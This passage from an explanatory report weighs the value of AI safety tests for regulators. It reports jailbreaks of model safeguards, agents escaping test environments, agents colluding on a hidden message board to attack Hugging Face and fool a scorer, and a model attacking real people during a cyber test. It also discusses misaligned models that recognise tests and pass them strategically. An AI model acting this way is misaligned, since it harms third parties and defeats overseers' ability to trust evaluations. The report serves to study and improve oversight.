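With a 5 percent prior probability of danger, the expected loss from a filtered release is $10m + (0.05 × 0.1 × $2,000m), or $20m, compared with $60m for restricting the model and $100m for releasing it without a filter. If the broad test flags the model, the expected loss with the filter rises to about $48m, still less than the $60m from restricting it. If the test clears the model, the loss with the filter falls to about $11m, slightly less than the $13m from an unfiltered release. The regulator should choose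 the filter whatever the result, so adding it as a third option reduces the test's value from $35.9m to zero.

The useful question is now whether the filter works. If red-teamers could answer it with certainty, the regulator would restrict the model whenever they found a hole, and the expected loss would fall from $20m to $15m. If the developer could instead repair the hole for $2m, the expected loss would fall to $10.2m. Red-teaming is therefore worth $5m without the repair option and $9.8m with it.

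This result depends on the filter costing less than about $12m. Above that, the regulator would want to switch it off after a clean result, so the broad test would have some value again. Real safeguards vary in how much use they affect. Anthropic expected the Opus 4 safeguards to affect only a narrow range of traffic, but a filter covering all of biology would deny many researchers the model's help.

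Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, led OpenAI to repair the safeguards on ChatGPT agent. OpenAI gave the institute early versions of the safeguards and information that ordinary attackers wouldn't have, such as the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. Over four rounds of testing, the institute found seven universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past the safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests, and OpenAI patched them all. Specialists with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted another 179 attempts for review, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI fixed these before release or decided on closer inspection that the content was acceptable.

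None of these findings stopped the release, but they probably made the product safer. A regulator that counted only decisions to release or withhold a model would give this testing no credit.

### When a result kept a model from the public

Mythos Preview is the only one of the four models that its developer kept from general release. Anthropic reports in the system card that the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company gave access to a small number of partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. It attributes the decision "largely" to these abilities, so there may have been other reasons.

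Anthropic's written safety policy did not require the restriction. The tests that the policy did require, which covered biological weapons, misaligned models and other risks, led the company to conclude that catastrophic risk remained low. A regulator that required only these tests might have missed the most important result. Anthropic had also made an earlier decision about whether to allow wide use of the model inside the company. For the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before making that decision, and the model passed.

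Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Filters redirected requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. In April, Anthropic had made strong safeguards a condition of general release, so it would almost certainly have used the hacking filter whatever Fable 5's own scores were.

Test results may have made more difference to the biology filter. In one test, the models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The company cited this as an example of the growing scientific ability that led it to extend the filter beyond a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Its concern about well-resourced attackers was another reason.

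The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a short period of testing, but the finding did not delay Anthropic's launch of the model. The company said that preventing every such jailbreak was probably impossible and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch. A test can still be useful when its result doesn't change a release, because a different result might have stopped it. In this case, a complete and easily repeated jailbreak might have done so. However, outsiders can't tell how bad a finding would have had to be, because Anthropic's stated condition was that the safeguards be "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse".

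The US government soon had to make a similar judgment. On 12 June, three days after the launch, it imposed export controls because Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. If so, attackers could still get the same help from other models while Fable 5 was suspended.

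The government argued that the workaround had opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, as Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen the findings, said they did not show a jailbreak, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

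The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the Commerce Secretary reserved the right to reimpose controls.

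Nobody had agreed beforehand which kind of jailbreak would justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The scale would help regulators only if they also said what they would do at each level.

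### What prompted OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI announced two pauses in training in the late summer of 2026. Incidents prompted both, rather than poor scores on scheduled tests.

In August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links the pause to the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the break-in happened when an unreleased model reached outside systems while OpenAI was testing its hacking skills. But the alarming event was the model's escape from the test environment, which no score would have recorded.

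The September pause followed an incident on the 20th. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network controls and reached the live internet. OpenAI had assumed this could not happen in its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe. The company stopped the training run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites. In its incident report, however, OpenAI gave the network gap as the reason.

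OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case from July that shows the limits of scheduled tests more directly. Employees using a model designed for long tasks saw kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations.

A law that required tests only before public release might not have covered any of these decisions, which were about whether to continue training or let employees use a model. A regulator who wants tests to inform such decisions has to name them in the rule. The regulator should also require developers to report incidents, because incidents reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

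Two of OpenAI's responses in August connected evidence to a decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs and evaluations to gather more evidence of alignment. The company also adopted a rule for its automated monitors that staff must immediately pause the training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

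### Counting the other uses of a test

People use evaluations for more than release decisions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists developers, users, regulators and civil society among those who rely on them. A company might use the results to decide whether a model is safe enough for its customers, and a legislator to decide whether the law needs changing. Rejecting a test just because it cannot change one release would be a mistake.

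Most of these uses are decisions too, so the regulator can value them in the same way. For each one, it should name who would act on the result, what they would do differently, how likely that is and how much the change would help. For instance, the Mythos Preview results led Anthropic to develop the safeguards it later put on Fable 5. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, was even better at hacking, so Anthropic set its filter to block more borderline requests.

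In the running example, with a prior of 20 percent and the original two options, the broad test was worth nothing to the release decision and cost $13m. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is also a 20 percent chance that the test's result would lead the developer to add a safeguard to its next model, and that this would save $50m. This second use is worth $10m and reduces the test's net loss to $3m. The regulator should count only gains that would not happen otherwise. If the developer would add the safeguard anyway, the second use is worth nothing. If two decisions would prevent the same attack, the regulator should count the benefit only once.

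A developer who expects a test may build a safer model. This benefit could be large even if the result never surprises anyone, but it comes from the incentive, so the regulator should estimate it separately from the value of the information.

Publishing results can also help with decisions nobody can yet foresee. Years later, a researcher might use old scores to study how quickly a dangerous ability developed. Anthropic's trial is a small example, because Sonnet 3.7's earlier result of 1.53 times the control group's score made the jump to 2.53 for Opus 4 easier to interpret. A regulator can guess at the value of such uses but has little basis for estimating their probability.

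The value of accountability is even harder to estimate. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that in 2023 the company promised to define the next level of protection above the one it later applied to Opus 4 before reaching that lower level. The post argues that Anthropic broke this promise, because its published policy still contained no such definition. Outsiders could make this criticism only because the company had published both its commitment and its decision about the model. Many people would say that the public is entitled to this information whether or not anyone acts on it.

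Such benefits can justify a test, but people can claim them for almost any test. The regulator should therefore first value the decisions it can identify, then ask whether the other benefits make up the shortfall. In the example, a defender of the test would have to argue that better incentives, public knowledge and accountability are together worth at least $3m.

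## Estimating how far a test result should change the regulator's belief

In the running example, whose figures are all assumptions, the broad test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. A flag from this test raises the chance of danger from 5 to 19 percent, and a clean result lowers it to 0.65 percent. Likelihood ratios give the same answers. For a flag, the ratio is 4.5, so the odds become 5/95 × 4.5, or 0.237. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 19 percent.

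The regulator rarely has figures like the 0.9 and 0.8 for a real test. Evaluators usually report a score, such as 17 questions out of 33. To use it, the regulator needs to know how often a dangerous model would score that high and how often a safe one would.

### Why the accuracy of AI tests is seldom known

Doctors measure a test's sensitivity by running it on patients whose illness they have confirmed another way, such as with a biopsy. AI evaluators have few models to work with, and for the worst harms they have no confirmed cases to check against. A test's accuracy also depends on its procedure and scoring rule. Bandana Kaur of the company APIsec points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that changing either one changes the measured rate of harmful answers, even if the model stays the same.

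Kaur proposes a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Evaluators run their procedure on it and count how often they detect the ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report the detection rate, and without it nobody can tell how informative a clean result is. Specificity is even harder to estimate, because evaluators need models that they know to be acceptable. If evaluators can only put an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, using that limit gives a cautious estimate of how informative a clean result is.

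A few controls leave a test's sensitivity very uncertain. If a test flags nine of ten dangerous reference models, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. The broad test in the running example stops being useful below a sensitivity of about 53 percent, just under the low end of that interval, so the regulator could only just rely on it. The regulator would learn even less from ten versions of the same model, since they probably share the same quirks.

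Regulators could also store each model's early test results unchanged and compare them with stronger evidence as it arrives, such as an uplift trial, a test that better draws out the model's abilities, or an incident. Once they had done this for enough models, they could count how many of the dangerous ones the early test had flagged.

That count can mislead if the regulator pays for an uplift trial only when the broad test flags a model. Among 1,000 models, the trials would find the 45 dangerous ones that the test flagged, but the 5 that it cleared would never go to trial. The test would then appear to have caught every dangerous model. Medical researchers call this verification bias. The regulator can correct for it by also running trials on a random sample of the cleared models. But a sample of one in ten would contain, on average, only 0.5 dangerous models, and real regulators see far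 fewer than 1,000 models.

Later evidence may not settle how accurate a test is either. Anthropic's uplift trial of Claude Opus 4 used small groups and gave a result close to the company's limit. An absence of incidents could mean that the safeguards worked, not that the model lacked the ability. A test may also be less sensitive on new models than on the old ones where its sensitivity was measured. For some years, then, a regulator will have to use a range of plausible accuracies and check whether the decision would be the same at both ends.

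### Easy tests and hard tests

Luca Righetti's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) argues that an easy test for biological weapons risk is more informative when a model fails it than when it passes. A model that can't answer questions about viruses is probably safe, because it is unlikely to be able to teach a novice to make one, but a model that can answer them may still be harmless.

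Righetti works through tests of increasing difficulty. The UK government's AI institute asked models hard biology questions, and the models did as well as doctoral students who could spend an hour on each question and look up anything. Because knowing facts is not the same as getting an experiment to work, the start-up Future House asked models to work out why laboratory procedures had failed. They did much worse than researchers with doctorates. This was somewhat reassuring, although the researchers could use tools and the models could not. If a later model passed, a sceptic could still say that a novice wouldn't know what to ask it or have the manual skills to follow its advice.

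In the table, a "flag" is a high score on a test of dangerous ability and a "clean result" is a low one. The prior is 5 percent, the losses come from the running example, and all the accuracies are invented.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance of danger after a flag | Chance of danger after a clean result | Value of the test ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.30 | 6.9% | 0.35% | 15.2 |
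| Easy, with newer models | 0.98 | 0.05 | 5.1% | 2.1% | 0.9 |
| Broad | 0.90 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.65% | 35.9 |
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.98 | 61% | 2.1% | 17.1 |

A flag from the easy test hardly changes the regulator's belief, but a clean result cuts the chance of danger to about a fourteenth of what it was. The second row shows the same test after models improve and more of the safe ones also get high scores. The test still flags nearly every dangerous model, but it clears so few safe ones that it is worth almost nothing.

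This has already happened to some difficult tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It could not, and the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

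Righetti worries that models will match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still think the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. Righetti proposes starting with a test that would convince nearly everyone. Non-experts would spend about three months in a simple laboratory trying to make a relatively harmless virus, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. People would still have to agree on what success rate is alarming, such as 5 percent or 50 percent of participants.

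One commenter on the post preferred a series of tests matched to different levels of danger, and thought that lack of laboratory skill was a weak defence because so many people have some skill. According to another comment, if both groups in the trial did well, the AI would not be making the difference and safeguards on models would do little good.

Which kind of test to require depends on what would happen without it. Righetti imagines a reader who runs a company and will release the model unless the evidence against it is strong. Only a convincing flag is useful to that executive, so harder tests are better. The regulator in the running example would restrict the model by default, and in the table the broad test is worth more to it than the strict one.

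### How much a clean result proves about rare harms

Many safety tests send a model a list of harmful requests and count how often it gives a harmful answer. The share of requests that get one is the harm rate. Kaur calculates how far a perfectly clean result should move someone who is deciding between a higher harm rate, h₁, and a lower one, h₀:

Likelihood ratio of a clean result = [(1 − h₁)/(1 − h₀)]ⁿ

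Here n is the number of prompts. The expression in square brackets is the probability that one kind of model responds safely to one prompt, divided by the same probability for the other kind. Each further prompt multiplies the overall ratio by this amount.

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 0.1 percent of such requests and a better model to 0.05 percent. The worse model has a 59 percent chance of giving no harmful answers to the 520 prompts, and the better model has a 77 percent chance. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77. This is weak evidence, since a ratio of 1 means no evidence. If "dangerous" and "safe" in the running example meant these two rates, a clean result would lower the chance of danger from 5 percent to 3.9 percent. The regulator would still restrict the model, so the test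 would have no value for that decision.

The evidence needed depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. In Kaur's rule, the likelihood ratio of a clean result must be no higher than

τ = 1/(L × O₀)

where L is the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and O₀ is the prior odds of danger. In the running example, L is about 32 and the prior odds are 5/95, so τ is about 0.59. Reaching it would take 1,063 clean prompts. If both harm rates were ten times lower, it would take about 10,600. The number of prompts therefore follows from the decision, and a regulator who hasn't stated the losses has no principled way to choose it.

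Kaur also calculates the risk of false certification, which is the chance that a model with a given harm rate passes by producing no harmful answers during the test. At a harm rate of 1 percent, a test needs 299 prompts to keep that chance below 5 percent. At 0.1 percent, it needs 2,995, and a 520-prompt test would pass such a model 59 percent of the time.

Keeping false certification below 5 percent is the same as requiring a sensitivity above 95 percent. This requirement doesn't limit how often safer models are flagged. With 299 prompts, a model with a harm rate of 0.5 percent would have only about a 22 percent chance of producing no harmful responses. A rule that allowed no harmful responses would therefore flag most models with half the harm rate of the one it is meant to catch.

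A single harmful answer can even be reassuring. If the regulator is deciding whether a model's harm rate is 1 percent or 0.5 percent, it should expect about five harmful answers in 520 at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. Seeing only one favours the lower rate by about seven to one. For rarer harms, a single harmful answer instead favours the higher rate, and it is stronger evidence than seeing none.

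All these figures assume that the trials are independent, and that the developer reports every run. Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction:

Effective number of prompts = n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153. The likelihood ratio in the first example then goes from 0.77 to about 0.93. Kaur calls this correction a rough one, but any positive correlation makes a clean result weaker. (Two different tests with the same blind spot also tell the regulator less than two independent ones.)

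The same rule applies to human red-teamers. An expert who tries a hundred attacks, adjusting each in light of the last, has run one trial, though it can still be a very good one. Kaur imagines a campaign that succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.11, about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts would give at the harm rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent. If the campaign would also break 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure is much weaker evidence, with a ratio of 0.67. An informative test has to separate the two kinds of model, so a high success rate for attackers is not enough.

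### Whether the test resembles the route to harm

Adding more prompts can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies two premises behind many arguments that a model is safe. One is that a model that doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't cause harm with it. The other is that evaluators will see warning signs before a dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart had argued in an earlier paper that developers should state and justify such assumptions.

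The first premise fails if the evaluators don't bring out the model's full abilities. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, repeated a study that had tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo could find and exploit memory flaws in software. With the newer GPT-4 Turbo and better tools, the score on one group of tasks rose from 2 percent to 71 percent, according to Righetti. The change of model accounts for some of that increase, but a regulator who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated what would soon be possible.

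It also fails if the harm would come about in a way the test doesn't cover. Suppose, again with invented figures, that only 70 percent of dangerous models would do harm by the route the broad test examines. The test flags 90 percent of those, but only 20 percent of the others, the same rate as for safe models. Its overall sensitivity is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69, and its value falls from $35.9m to $15.5m. If fewer than about 47 percent of dangerous models would take the tested route, the test is worth nothing. Someone who knows how attacks happen may judge that share better than someone who knows how to build tests.

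Kaur compared the wording of two public test sets of harmful requests with that of 9,089 requests from actual users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' requests. This shows that the tests don't represent ordinary use, but since most users are not attackers, a comparison with real attempts at misuse would be more useful. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attempts.

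### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that the International AI Safety Report lists models' ability to recognise tests among the key developments of the past year. The UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of the episodes in one test. This figure is from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings.

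The 96 percent doesn't show how often the model behaved differently as a result. Anthropic has looked for such an effect by examining the model's internal workings. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how the choices changed, or by how much.

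Research on other models is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. Altering models' internal representation of being tested has also changed their behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model may recognise a test without writing about it.

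Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might misbehave because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. A developer could use this to explain away a bad result, but a case from July 2026 suggests treating that explanation with caution. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought it was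 in a simulation.

Clean results are harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, after the incident, Anthropic and the institute disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could have come from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Either would produce a clean result, so the result alone can't show which one caused the improvement.

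In the running example, suppose that some dangerous models recognise the broad test and pass it for that reason. If more than about 41 percent of dangerous models do this, the test's sensitivity falls below the useful minimum of 53 percent. If all of them do, every dangerous model passes while the test still wrongly flags 20 percent of safe ones, so a clean result raises the chance of danger from 5 percent to 6.2 percent.

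### The formal argument and the replies to it

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, by Vojtěch Kovařík and colleagues, works through a similar case. A company gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 tests and, if the assistant passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant is misaligned and inclined to write insecure code.

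Suppose first that a misaligned assistant misbehaves at random on 1 percent of tasks, whether or not they are tests. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. An aligned assistant always passes, so a clean record is very strong evidence that the assistant is aligned.

If the misaligned assistant can always tell a test from real use and cares only about what happens in real use, it has no reason to misbehave in a test, so it passes every time, just as the aligned one does. The likelihood ratio of a clean record is then 1, however many tests are run, and the chance of misalignment is still 50 percent. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that testing gives no information about behaviour in real use when these conditions hold. They add that a test can still show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, because a model can't pretend to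 be more capable than it is.

In the third case, the assistant can't tell testing from real use, so if it misbehaves in use, it also risks misbehaving in tests. Misbehaving more often would gain it more in use but make it more likely to fail the tests. In the simplest version of the model, its best compromise is to misbehave on about 1 task in 1,000. It then has a 37 percent chance of passing, and if it passes, it causes about 10 security flaws instead of thousands. A clean record should lower the regulator's estimate of the chance of misalignment from 50 percent to about 27 percent. Testing in this case catches most misaligned assistants and restrains the others.

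In a case between the last two, the assistant gets occasional clues. Whether more tests help then depends on where the clues appear. If real use contains signs that the tests can't reproduce, adding tests may not improve the chance of catching a misaligned model.

Evaluators may be able to make tests realistic enough to satisfy the third case, and there is some evidence for this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test setting whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. The paper still lists evaluation awareness among the remaining limitations, and its result covers only models from early 2026. Kovařík and colleagues regard it as an open question whether tests will stay realistic enough, because more capable AI will help people build realistic tests but will also be better at recognizing them.

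Another approach is to examine the model's internal states. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that a simple classifier reading the internal states of six models could separate test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to these states to counter test recognition, whether or not a model says it recognizes the test. For instance, they could alter a model's internal representations during a test and see whether it still behaves well. Kovařík and colleagues answer that an advanced model might also learn to make such methods give misleading results, though this may be harder than doing so on an ordinary test.

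Kovařík and colleagues disagree with people who would wait for more evidence that models behave strategically before worrying about these problems, because such behaviour might go undetected and solutions take time to develop. They also think the evidence is far from conclusive for the view that testing is bound to fail against a sufficiently intelligent system and gives a false sense of safety in the meantime.

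The argument matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave. It also weakens Righetti's asymmetry, because a low score on an easy test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. The regulator could ask evaluators to report, along with any clean result, how often the model appeared to recognise the test and what happened when they raised or lowered that rate. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. If a developer can't supply this information, the regulator should assume a lower sensitivity for the test.

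## Counting the costs of testing and of waiting for results

In the running example, the broad test costs $5m to run and another $8m in benefits lost while waiting for the result. Both figures are assumptions, like everything else in the example. If the test takes four weeks, which matches the EU Code's example of 20 business days, each week of waiting costs $2m.

A regulator estimating the costs of a real test should count only those the requirement adds. If the developer would have run the same test anyway, the requirement adds neither expense nor information.

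### Building the test, running it and reading the results

Building a test is a fixed cost, so the cost per model depends on how many models the test is used on before it goes out of date. If a test costs $12m to build and $2m to run on each model, and stays informative for four models, the cost per model is $5m, as in the running example. If the test is informative for only one model, the cost is $14m, and the net benefit falls from $22.9m to $13.9m. This could easily happen with tests of dangerous abilities, since METR's hardest software tasks could no longer set an upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do.

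Published accounts of AI tests tend to give their size but not their price. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) does give a dollar figure, though for an investigation, which is more work than a routine test. It estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A regulator who budgets for a large agent test should also budget for someone to find out what the agents did.

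The regulator can start estimating the cost of a trial with human participants by counting the hours they work. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people worked for up to two days. Two groups of ten, at eight hours a day, would work 320 hours. The laboratory trial that Righetti proposed would last about three months, so 20 people working full time would work about 9,600 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, participants would cost $32,000 in the short trial and $960,000 in the long one, before paying for laboratory space, instructors and graders. Even $960,000 is less than a fifth of the $5m in the running example. The wait is a bigger obstacle, because 13 weeks at $2m a week would cost $26m.

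Salaries understate the cost of experts who are in short supply. Suppose only one team can test biological safeguards properly, and a rule makes it spend a month on a test worth $5m when it could have run one worth $20m. Whatever the team charges, the cost of that month is $20m, the value of the test it could have run instead.

Outside evaluators may also need access to unreleased models or confidential records. The developer's staff have to prepare the data, answer questions and check what the evaluators can publish, and wider access makes a leak more likely. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI on 29 July 2026, planning to spend two days there. They returned twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data, and spent six days there in total. METR published its findings on 26 August, four weeks after the first visit,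 and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

### Harm caused by the test itself

The incident they were investigating shows that a test can harm people who have nothing to do with it. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran the tasks in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet, and switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability.

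Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the test broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets on its live service, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They also obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Checking beforehand that every task had a solution would have made the test more expensive to build, but it might have removed much of the agents' reason to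 cheat.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. A week later, agents overloaded an internal service and took it offline. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It didn't connect its own agents with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

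OpenAI then had to rebuild the affected computer cluster, database and storage. It disabled ExploitGym, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that was mainly responsible. The company had never intended to release that model, so the test could not have improved a release decision. The scores might still have helped design safeguards for later models.

OpenAI says the guardrails on its released products would have classified the activity as unsafe. Removing safeguards can make a capability test more informative, but it also makes the test more dangerous. A regulator could let developers remove the filters that would lower a model's score, while requiring monitoring that can halt the run.

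The running example has so far set the harm from testing at zero. If an accident would cost $1,000m, a 2.3 percent chance of one would cancel the test's whole net benefit of $22.9m. Nobody has a reliable figure for that chance. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count combines very different events and leaves out the number of tests that ended without trouble. OpenAI ran ExploitGym on its own initiative, so the regulator should count only the extra risk that a rule requiring such tests would create.

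### How chemical regulators put a price on delay

Toxicologists faced slow and expensive tests long before AI evaluators did. They traditionally test whether a chemical causes cancer by exposing rats or mice to it for most of the animals' lives. In 1988 Lester Lave and colleagues calculated whether this test was worth its cost compared with no testing, and found that for most chemicals it was not. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) summarises their calculation, which used a two-by-two table much like the one behind the running example: the chemical either causes cancer in people or doesn't, and the rodent test is either positive or negative.

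Waiting for a test's results may cost more than the test itself. Harrill (2024), in *The Scientific Underpinnings of the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP)*, imagines a chemical that costs each of 100,000 people $10,000 a year in illness. Five years of exposure would cost $5bn, so a regulator who acts after two years instead of five would save $3bn. A two-year rodent test costs $1m to $4m.

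Hagiwara and colleagues include the cost of delay in their value-of-information calculation. They add up the harm to health and the cost of controlling the chemical over 20 years, discounted at 5 percent a year. They first calculate the value a test would have if its result arrived at once. To find the cost of delay, they repeat the calculation with controls starting only after the test is complete and its results analysed. They subtract this cost from the test's value to get the "value after delay", and then subtract the direct cost of the test.

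One example of the method uses an invented chemical that reaches 350 million people and may kill some of them. Before testing, estimates of its toxicity span a factor of ten million. Test A takes one year, costs $5,000 and narrows the range to a factor of 10,000. Test B takes five years, costs $5m and narrows the range to a factor of 100.

The value of each test depends on how the regulator makes decisions. A fixed-target regulator wants to keep the lifetime risk of death below one in ten million. It cuts exposure by 90 percent if it is at least 95 percent sure the risk is above the target, and does nothing if it is at least 95 percent sure the risk is below it. Otherwise it waits for more evidence. A cost-benefit regulator chooses the cut in exposure with the lowest expected total cost, and can always act on what it knows.

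| Figures in $m | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed-target regulator** | | |
| Value if immediate | 31,414 | 36,704 |
| Cost of delay | 2,559 | 13,594 |
| Value after delay | 28,855 | 23,110 |
| **Cost-benefit regulator** | | |
| Value if immediate | 9,817 | 11,272 |
| Cost of delay | 2,859 | 13,536 |
| Value after delay | 6,958 | −2,263 |

(For the cost-benefit regulator, the paper's text gives much lower immediate values and costs of delay. Only the figures in its table, used here, agree with the values after delay.)

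Both regulators prefer test A once delay is taken into account, though they would prefer the more precise test B if results arrived immediately. The cost-benefit regulator would be better off with no test than with test B, because it could cut exposure by 73 percent based on what it already knows, and waiting for test B would delay that protection by five years. Even perfect information would be worth −$2,046m to this regulator if it took five years to arrive.

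In Hagiwara and colleagues' analysis, delay can make a test's value negative because they assume that a regulator who orders a test does nothing until the result is in. If the regulator could cut exposure immediately and adjust the cut later, delay would reduce the information's value but could never make it negative. The analysis is therefore consistent with Good's theorem that free information can't hurt an ideal decision-maker.

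A test never has negative value for the fixed-target regulator because, in these scenarios, the regulator can't act without more evidence anyway. Part of the test's value therefore comes from the regulator's own decision rule. Letting the regulator take provisional measures might do more good than a better test would.

Precision becomes more valuable when unnecessary restrictions are expensive. When Hagiwara and colleagues doubled the maximum cost of controls, test B became worthwhile for the cost-benefit regulator too, although test A was still better.

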